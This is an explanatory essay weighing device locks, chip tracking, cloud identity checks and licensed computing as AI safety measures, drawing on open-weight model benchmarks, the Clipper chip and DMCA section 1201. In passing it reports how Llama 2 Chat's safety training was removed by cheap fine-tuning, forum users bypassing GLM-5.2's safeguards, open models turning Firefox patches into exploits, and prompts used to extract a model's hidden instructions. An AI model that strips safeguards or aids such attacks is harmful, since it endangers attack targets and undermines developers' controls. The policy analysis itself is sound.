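# Restricting General-Purpose Computing for AI Safety: The Case For and Against Locked Devices, Tracked Chips and Licensed Computing

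## What restricting general-purpose computing means, and why AI safety is given as a reason

A general-purpose computer can run any program its owner gives it, including programs its maker never foresaw. Most laptops, phones, game consoles and servers have general-purpose hardware, even if their makers restrict which programs it runs. Restricting general-purpose computing means limiting which programs people may run or which hardware they may run them on, or requiring them to get permission. Film studios have sought such limits to stop copying, and phone makers have sought them to stop malware.

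AI safety is a newer reason for restricting computing. The field studies how AI systems might cause serious harm, through accident or misuse, and how to prevent it. Its worst cases include a model that helps someone design a pathogen and a model that pursues goals its developers never intended. Some researchers conclude that controls should focus on hardware, because data centers are harder to hide than model files, which are easy to copy. It is much less clear whether this reasoning extends to the computers people own at home.

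### Every program except one

The difficulty comes from what a computer is. A human clerk who calculates by following a book of rules can do a different job if given a different book. A digital computer stores its rules in memory as a table of instructions, so a new table lets the same machine do a new task. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, concluded that, speed aside, nobody needs to design new machines for new computing processes, because one digital computer, suitably programmed, can do them all.

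An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, plus a program that multiplies them. A laptop does that multiplication on the same circuits it uses for spreadsheets and everything else, so there is no separate AI part that an engineer could leave out. Blocking one kind of program but not others requires checking what the owner runs and deciding whether to allow it.

A program's ability to judge other programs has a mathematical limit. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavior, unless all programs have that behavior or none do. A checker can block every program it cannot prove harmless, which means losing some harmless software, or allow every program it cannot prove harmful, which means letting some harmful software through. Filters such as antivirus software can still be useful, but somebody has to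 choose which kind of error device owners will face.

Engineers have two main ways around the problem. One is to check who issued a program rather than what it does. Code signing attaches a cryptographic mark that identifies a program's issuer, so a device can refuse any program without an accepted mark. A walled garden is a device or platform that runs only software the platform owner has approved, and sideloading is installing an app from outside the official store. Remote attestation gives a distant party cryptographic proof of what software a device is running. Unapproved programs can still run on such systems if an approved program can itself run other programs, as every web browser does.

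The other way is to leave the computer general-purpose but install software that monitors what it does. The writer and activist Doctorow (2011) called this "a computer with spyware" in *The Coming War on General Computation*.

Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics and AI chips, tried the second approach in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up the graphics cards it sold to gamers. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the control software for a new card would detect specific attributes of the algorithm for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut mining speed by about half. Determined miners soon got around the limiter and lost little or no speed. Some mined a second currency at the same time to use the card's full performance, and others used software that defeated the check. Nvidia dropped the limiter about a month after Ethereum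 abandoned that kind of mining in September 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). In the magazine's own test on a related currency, removing the limiter raised a card's output from 75 million to over 103 million calculations a second, which means that owners who had not evaded it had been losing about a quarter of the card's speed.

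Nvidia had unusually good conditions for this attempt because it had designed the chip, written the control software, and targeted a single well-documented algorithm. AI software is harder to identify because the multiplications at its core also occur in graphics and scientific simulation.

### Five places where a restriction can apply

Restrictions differ in where they take hold, and the place largely settles who feels them.

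The first place to restrict computing is the chip. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports, verifies or limits how the chip is used. In November 2026 the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of exported AI chips to stop smuggling to China, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported. The Act might not require a mechanism in the chip, however. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March accepts on-site audits as one of about four options, from which the Commerce Department would choose.

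The next layer is the device and its operating system. According to Doctorow, Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld game console, checked its own firmware for alterations and disabled itself if it found any. The app store is one layer further out. Apple reviews every app before it appears in the App Store, and in most countries iPhone owners have no other ordinary way to install apps.

The fourth place is the rented cloud machine. Most AI developers rent their compute, or processing power, from cloud companies, which can ask who they are. A rule that requires cloud companies to ask is called a know-your-customer rule. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes one from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who rented enough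 compute to train a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Renting that much would have cost at least $100 million at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Finally, restrictions can apply to the AI model or its developer. The same order required American companies to notify the government before training a model above that threshold and to share their safety test results. Developers also set their own limits on models they host, but under a zero data retention policy the provider stores neither prompts nor answers, so there is little record of what a customer did.

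Licensed computing cuts across these places. The term covers any rule under which owning, renting or fully using computing hardware requires permission or registration.

### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and inference is running the finished model. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, is a single enormous job, while inference is many small ones. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a large model took perhaps a few dozen chips, and they noted that an image generator already ran, slowly, on a phone. In total, inference uses more computing than training, and Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90 percent of its workload.

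A rule with a training threshold covers the developer of a model but not the people who download it. That matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The rule also doesn't cover fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. With $200 and one graphics chip, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat, which then answered the vast majority of their harmful requests. A lock on phones and laptops, by contrast, does nothing about a dangerous model that a company trains and runs in its own data center.

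### Why anyone would restrict computers at all

The most general argument comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). None so far has been black, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Making a nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom argues that if it had required only glass, metal and a battery, many cities would have been lost.

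Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals who are preparing a forbidden act, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

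The argument depends on the few people who want to cause destruction. If N people can use a weapon and a fraction p of them would, the expected number of attacks is N × p. Bostrom finds it plausible that p exceeds one in a million. If eight billion people all had the means, that would give more than 8,000 attackers, and punishment would not deter them.

Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers civilization could survive. If that number could lie anywhere within a range of three to six powers of ten, halving the attackers, a shift of only 0.3 powers of ten, would seldom change the outcome. The same calculation applies to access, because N and p are multiplied together. To reduce the risk much, a restriction would therefore have to keep a dangerous capability from nearly all the people who would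 otherwise have it, not just half.

AI is not the paper's main subject, but its argument extends easily to computers. Suppose a model that could guide a novice through building a pathogen ran on an ordinary laptop. Laptops would then play the same role as the glass and the batteries. Bostrom's argument supports device locks less than their advocates might expect, because he regards restricting materials as useless once they are everywhere. The remaining option is very intrusive policing. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a camera and microphone, and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

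The reasoning favors acting earlier, while the dangerous capability still depends on something scarce. In Bostrom's biological example, a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so customers wouldn't need to own the machines. The equivalent for AI chips is a cloud provider with a know-your-customer rule.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance, but warns readers that he isn't dismissing them. The hypothesis also doesn't identify which technology is the black ball, so anyone who uses it to justify a particular restriction still has to show that the restricted capability would be that destructive in the hands of everyone who would otherwise have it.

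Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, make the practical half of the case. They argue, for four reasons, that compute is a better point of control than the other ingredients of AI.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia data-center chips, draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a correspondingly large building. (The H100 has become a unit of measurement, and an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one such chip.) Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or a leaked model can be in many places at once. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in a few firms. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, it relied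 on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips. The authors compare chips with uranium for this reason.

They add that regulating only how models are used would fail, because copies are too easy to move and too cheap to run. Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, said in *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge news release about the work, that governing models after deployment could be "like chasing shadows".

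All four properties describe large clusters of specialized chips and apply poorly to a single gaming computer. They also weaken over time, as better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of any given level of ability. Some capable systems never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on compute cannot reliably cover the hardware that runs a few copies of a small model.

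### Who asks for what

Because of that concession, their first recommended safeguard is to exclude consumer hardware and non-AI chips. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Most AI safety proposals target the same small share of chips, although a proposed treaty would also forbid fairly small unmonitored clusters. AISafety.info, an introductory site, noted that many safety researchers expect controls on compute to help avert existential risks, but it counted few such policies in force as of November 2024. Some writers support one kind of control but resist another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that restricting access to models may undermine safety, but still treats rules at the hardware layer as a necessary component.

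Other restrictions have different justifications. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act want to keep advanced chips from China. Apple and Google defend their control over phone apps mainly as protection against malware and fraud. Those aims may justify the controls, but they don't show that the controls would help prevent an AI catastrophe. Defending an app-store lock as an AI safety measure requires a separate argument.

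Four questions apply to any of these measures, whatever its stated purpose.

1. Would it stop the harm? For a catastrophic risk the measure has to hold against the most determined people, and Nvidia's limiter mostly slowed the others.
2. Whom else does it burden? Identity checks on customers who spend $100 million on computing touch a few large companies. A lock on every phone touches everyone who owns one, including people who write their own software.
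3. Who holds the power to refuse? It may be a regulator under judicial review, a company with products of its own to sell, or several parties who must all agree. A remote off switch also serves whoever steals control of it.
4. Would a narrower measure do as well? Sastry and colleagues would keep controls on compute for harms so large that no one could pay for them afterward, and leave the rest to fines, liability and other penalties after the fact.

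## Capable AI models on home computers

Most people who use AI send their prompts to a company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. When people run an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else sees the prompts or answers, and no company can cut off their access. The case for restricting home computers therefore depends on how capable these models are and how soon they catch up with the most advanced ones.

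### What fits on one gaming card

A person with one high-end gaming card could run AI models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, an August 2025 study by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch worked out which open-weight models would fit on the best gaming card of the day, most recently Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It then fitted one trend line to the best scores of those models and another to the best scores of any model, and took the average distance between the two.

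The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score that includes both tests. The longest lag, 12.4 months, was on LM Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences.

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena figure is consistent with that warning, because users there ask their own questions. But on the same measure, home models were gaining 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

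In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers an excellent size for "a reasonably specced laptop". The model scored one point below GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that follows the same index, pairs GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. That puts the small model roughly half a year behind the frontier, about where Epoch AI's study would have placed it. One index is weak evidence, however, and Willison also found that by default the model reasons for longer than it needs to, which causes a longer delay on a home computer than in a data center.

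### Why the largest models need servers

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to work through the weights again. It can do this quickly only if the weights are stored in the graphics card's own memory. The size of that memory limits what an owner can run more than the speed of the chip does.

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size at some cost in quality. Epoch AI estimates that a 4-bit model takes about 0.54 bytes per weight in practice. The card also needs about 7 GB for the cache, a working record of the text so far, and about 2 GB for overhead. (The cache figure assumes a text of about 8,000 tokens.) This gives a simple formula:

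memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight + about 9 GB

At 16 bits, a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 GB for the weights and 63 GB in all, about twice the 32 GB on an RTX 5090. At 4 bits, the weights take 14.6 GB and the total is just under 24 GB, so the model barely fits on the older RTX 4090. The 5090 can hold a 4-bit model with about 40 billion weights. Real files are a little larger than the formula predicts. Willison gives 55.6 GB for the full version of an earlier 27-billion-weight Qwen model and 16.8 GB for a 4-bit version.

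The table compares that card with a small server containing eight 80 GB H100 chips, or 640 GB in total. The last row is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Fits a 32 GB gaming card? | Fits a 640 GB server? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | 54 GB | 15 GB | Only at 4 bits | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion) | 1,506 GB | 407 GB | No | Only at 4 bits |
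| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 5,600 GB | 1,512 GB | No | No |

Moonshot's download for Kimi K3 is 1.56 TB, so the company already stores most of the weights at about 4 bits each. Loading the weights into memory takes twenty H100 GPUs, and processing a prompt requires additional memory.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different weights. An owner could leave most of the model on the computer's drive and fetch weights as needed, but this is very slow. At 4 bits, 40 billion weights take up about 22 GB, and a fast consumer drive reads around 7 GB a second, so each token could take three seconds. Willison's 27-billion-weight model generated an answer of 4,444 tokens in just under three minutes. At three seconds a token, the same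 answer would take almost four hours.

There is no sharp line between home and server hardware, however. Willison has run a model with 125 billion weights on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine that Nvidia sells for AI work. But long answers reduce the size of model that a home machine can run. Epoch AI noted that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which expands the cache to about 16 GB. That would cut the largest usable model on an RTX 5090 from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion.

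### How far the largest open models trail

People who own or rent a server can run models closer to the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

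Results on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, suggest a longer lag. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compared open and closed models on eight private and nine public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds and counted the months between the first closed model to pass a threshold and the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several in September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, 4.3 months later. By this method, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

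The writers suspect that developers of open models train toward public tests or fail to filter test questions out of their training data, and they guess that the gap on real work is even larger. Two flaws in the data could exaggerate the gap measured on private tests, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts with zero data retention, and some hosts serve slightly degraded versions of the models. Some of the private tests are also only partly private, and the known leaks favor closed models.

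Sources also disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The LessWrong post finds that it was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it shrank from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026. The second estimate depends on a single index that includes public tests, so it is more likely to be skewed by models tuned to those tests.

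The gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed in October 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before. Moonshot had not yet released the weights but promised to do so by November 4. If the model is close to Kimi K3 in size, it will be too large to run on a gaming card.

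### Attackers and open models

Hacking is the misuse with the best evidence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers are using agent software that security testers built to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the spread of that software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models that run on other companies' servers.

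The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were novel and that the tools gave typical attackers more speed, scale and persistence, but no new capability. Martin's account doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so it can't show how many attacks a limit on open models would have prevented.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of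 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are a weaker guide to how the models would perform against well-protected targets.

Cost was no obstacle. A long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards were barely an obstacle either. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen users of Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's restrictions.

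Its successor, GLM-5.3, is more capable. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of a target program in 4 percent of trials. Anthropic's closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so in 6 percent, and GLM-5.2 never did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarizes an October 2026 experiment that tested GLM-5.3 on fixes for the Firefox browser. Software developers sometimes publish a fix before users receive the update, and the fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had reported a similar result for Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Because anyone can download GLM-5.3, closed developers can no longer keep this ability behind their own controls.

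Defenders can download open models too. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

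Little of this evidence involves home computers. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose August version has 1.7 trillion weights, both need a server. A lock on gaming cards wouldn't affect an attacker who rents the hardware or pays someone else to host the model. Identity checks at cloud companies would address this use more directly, at least where the host is legitimate and the law reaches it. The case for restricting home machines depends on a forecast that models small enough to run on them will soon be able to do the same things.

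### Will small models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will come close, even if the largest developers go on outspending everyone else. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs. It links training compute C, in FLOP, to the model's loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

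Loss can't fall below 1.7, however much compute anyone uses. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above that floor, so each successive increase lowers loss by a smaller amount.

Two hypothetical developers both start by spending $1,000 on a model. The "meek" one spends $1,000 on every new model, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both gain from cheaper chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (a factor of 2.8), so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. The difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years. It falls to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is then spending some 340,000 times as much. Under an older scaling law with a flatter curve, the peak comes at about year ten.

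People who download a finished model don't pay to train it, so the paper also models a fixed budget for inference. In that case the gap closes much faster. The paper assumes that the effective size of the model a given budget can run grows ninefold each year, so a small budget can soon run the largest model in existence. But that assumption is based on the prices of hosted models and fits home computers less well. Memory on the top gaming card rose only from 24 GB to 32 GB in one generation, so most of the gain at home would have to come from better small models.

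The paper acknowledges limits to its argument, which assumes that everyone trains on the same fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and training on AI-generated data both break that assumption. A tiny difference in loss can also hide a large difference in ability. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, for example, but a model has to learn arithmetic to predict them. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with many steps, and a slight edge may decide a contest between opponents, so both effects often apply to hacking.

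The paper's own data are mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, scores converged on those of frontier models, but when models were grouped by number of weights, the gap looked constant or growing. Later evidence doesn't show clear convergence either, as the lag figures above suggest. The paper's calculation assumes that better algorithms help both developers equally, but a leading company can keep its discoveries secret. Closed developers may also be able to train directly on feedback from their users, an advantage that could, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), let them dominate in at least one technical area.

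The risk of misuse, though, depends more on what a home model can do than on how far it trails the frontier. A model that could guide a novice through building a pathogen would be just as dangerous if a better one existed in a data center, except insofar as the better one helped with defense. The timing of the risk therefore depends on when a given ability reaches ordinary hardware. If the 2025 lag holds, that will be 6 to 12 months after the ability appears at the frontier, or later if benchmark tuning makes home models look more capable than they are. AISI describes the equivalent lag for open models in general as time for defenders to prepare. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the leaders are ahead a "governance window", and they warn that limits on total compute may not keep frontier abilities from spreading afterward.

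### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that hosts a model can improve its safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, a company that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options. Each copy runs without contacting the developer and keeps working even if the developer deletes the original. The developer also has no list of the people who hold copies.

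Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, but a criminal can ignore the license. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is also weak protection, as the $200 retraining of Llama 2 Chat showed.

The last point of control is therefore the decision to publish a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks. The delay was meant to give it time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and selected security partners got access first. Developers can also remove hacking material from the training data, and one proposal would ban new open-weight models. None of these steps affects models people already have.

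Controlling those models would mean controlling computers or the connections between them. Blocking downloads is the least intrusive method. Governments could order Hugging Face and similar sites to remove certain files, and many casual users would give up. But the 4-bit Qwen file is 16.8 GB and fits on a cheap memory stick, and one foreign site or file-sharing network is enough to keep a model in circulation. By Bostrom's calculation, stopping half of the dangerous users achieves very little.

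Inspecting devices would go further. A scanner could look for the digital fingerprints of banned files, but rounding the weights or training the model a little more changes the fingerprint. The scanner would have to recognize models by their structure or monitor the processor's activity, and it would miss some banned models and flag some permitted uses. Owners could also remove the scanner unless the device was built not to start with an altered operating system. To work against determined people, an inspection rule would therefore need code signing from startup onward, and probably remote attestation. Those are the components of a walled garden, and every capable computer would need them, even if its owner had never used an AI model.

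The remaining method is to alter the hardware. Manufacturers could add a limiter like the one Nvidia tried against cryptocurrency mining, or sell consumer cards with less memory. Less memory would also hurt people who edit video or run scientific simulations, and the cap would have to keep falling. In August 2026, a model with 27 billion weights scored within a point of a June model with 753 billion. If those index scores are a fair guide, a cap that excluded this year's capable models might admit next year's. The cap would apply only to new cards, so the RTX 4090s and 5090s that people already own could still run the models their owners had downloaded.

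## The Clipper chip and copyright locks: earlier attempts to restrict computers

In the 1990s the US government tried to keep its ability to wiretap phone calls as encryption spread, and the entertainment industry tried to stop people from copying films, music and games. In both cases, the people being restricted owned the devices and could take them apart. A limit on running AI models at home would face the same problem.

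### A phone chip with a spare key for the police

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary telephones, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Encryption was legal inside the United States, but the government classed it as a munition, so companies needed an arms license to export it. In April 1993 the government offered to let them export strong encryption without the license if they used the Clipper chip, which let the government recover the key to any call. This was called key escrow.

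Matt Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how a wiretap would have worked:

1. Two phones agree on a session key, an 80-bit number that encrypts one call.
2. The sender's chip transmits a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It holds the chip's serial number (32 bits), a copy of the session key encrypted with a "unit key" specific to that chip (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits). A "family key" shared by all the chips encrypts the whole block.
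3. The receiving chip checks the block and refuses to decrypt the call if the check fails.
4. Agents who have tapped the line open the block with the family key and read the serial number. They give it to two escrow agencies, each of which holds one share of the unit key.
5. The two shares combine into the unit key, which unlocks the session key and so the call.

The government persuaded AT&T to put the Clipper chip in its phone device and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices at over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the version without key escrow.

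Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, wondered what stopped people from using the encryption without giving the police a working key. He tested a card with a related chip that the National Security Agency had let him take home. He found that the receiving chip couldn't check the copy of the session key, because it didn't have the other chip's unit key. It relied instead on the checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could feed made-up blocks to a chip until it accepted one, after about 65,000 tries. The other phone would accept that block too, but police who opened it would find no usable key.

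The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page before Blaze's *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) was formally published. The National Institute of Standards and Technology replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective and that its use was "strictly voluntary" (NIST, 1994). But if use was voluntary, criminals could avoid key escrow by buying a different product, without needing to exploit the flaw.

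Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a sound checksum. Software was making encryption almost free, while Clipper required a chip that cost $26 once programmed, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. The database of keys would also have been an attractive target for spies. AT&T was the only company that sold a full product based on the system. By July 1994 the administration was already retreating toward escrow in software (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005), which also failed. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor was industry's warning that key escrow would hold back the global growth of American technology companies. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules, and courts had begun to treat source code as a form of speech.

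Officials had warned that encryption would shield criminals and terrorists. In 2010, Blaze notes, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could usually find the unencrypted message, or its key, on a computer somewhere. Later official wiretap reports record many more failures, because phones and messaging apps now encrypt by default. The warning was partly right, but it came true slowly enough for police to adapt.

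### A law against breaking locks

Copy protection had the same weakness as Clipper, because a customer who could play a film also had the means to unlock it. Congress responded in 1998 with section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Ordinary copyright law governs what people do with a work. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) explains that section 1201 also governs how they get access to it, so someone who breaks a lock for a lawful purpose can still violate the law. Because most machines now contain copyrighted software, the ban applies to tractors and kitchen equipment as well as films.

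Congress allowed the Librarian of Congress to grant temporary exemptions from the ban every three years, on the advice of the Register, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must prove that the ban is hindering lawful uses, or is likely to. The Librarian granted two exemptions in 2000, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). These exemptions let owners remove a phone's limits on which apps it runs, repair their own cars, and use another company's material in a 3D printer.

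The process is narrow and slow. In 2024 two repair groups asked for an exemption covering all commercial and industrial equipment. They got one only for retail food preparation machines, where their main evidence was a soft-serve ice cream machine whose error codes users couldn't interpret. The exemptions cover only breaking a lock. The law separately bans selling the tools for it, and the Librarian can't lift that ban. The next round is underway, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists ten groups of proposals, with the first comments due on December 7, 2026. The Register intends to renew every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew enough opposition to need a full review.

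### The Sony rootkit

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that secretly installed software on customers' Windows computers. Doctorow puts the number of discs at six million. The software blocked attempts to copy the music, and it hid itself by making Windows leave it out of lists of files and programs. Software that hides this way is called a rootkit. Sony's version hid any file whose name began with certain characters, so writers of malicious software soon used it to hide their own programs. Sony recalled the discs.

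Mark Russinovich, a security expert, exposed the rootkit on Sony's discs on October 31, 2005. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, had already found security flaws in the discs' copy protection. He held back his findings for several weeks while he asked lawyers about section 1201, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Customers' computers stayed exposed during those weeks.

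In 2001 Edward Felten, a Princeton professor, and his colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music watermarks after the recording industry threatened legal action, but they presented it later that year. The FBI arrested a Russian programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov, after he gave a talk in Las Vegas on the locks in Adobe's e-books. A jury later acquitted his employer. The Librarian of Congress allowed researchers to test insecure CD locks in 2006, a year after the Sony affair, but did not grant a general exemption for good-faith security research until 2015.

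### The 2024 decision on AI testing

In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of this research. Groups that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption objected that the exemption might extend to disc players with AI features.

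The Register agreed that the research was valuable but found that section 1201 was not the obstacle to it, so she recommended denying the request, and the Librarian denied it. The researchers were testing models on the developers' own servers, and the developers could close the researchers' accounts regardless of copyright law. The researchers' methods also did not amount to breaking a lock. A banned tester who opens a new account still enters a valid password, and one who spaces out requests stays within the service's limits. Prompts written to get past a model's safety training go through the system like any others.

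The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, disagreed on one point. It thought using such a prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention. The Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the denial was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

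Testers gained some legal clarity but no protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that breaking encryption for AI research other than security research probably remains illegal. That would matter more if developers began to ship encrypted models inside locked devices, because testers would then have to break the encryption to study the models.

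The case record also included a paper that found independent testers concentrated on Meta's models because they could download the weights and work without fear of losing an account. The image service Midjourney banned a researcher who had reported that it reproduced copyrighted images, and he had to open new accounts to finish his work. Locks on home computers could therefore make some safety research depend on permission from the companies being tested.

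### Doctorow's argument

In his 2011 talk, Doctorow concluded from the copyright fights that lawmakers, who aren't engineers, judge technical proposals by a rule of thumb that fails for computers. They assume they can safely remove a feature from a complex machine. This works for cars, which are complex and have a particular purpose. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars and people will still have cars. Nobody would ask for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, because a wheel is too simple and too widely useful to modify that way. Computers are as complex as cars but as general as wheels, so a request for a computer that can't copy films sounds modest even though no engineer knows how to build one.

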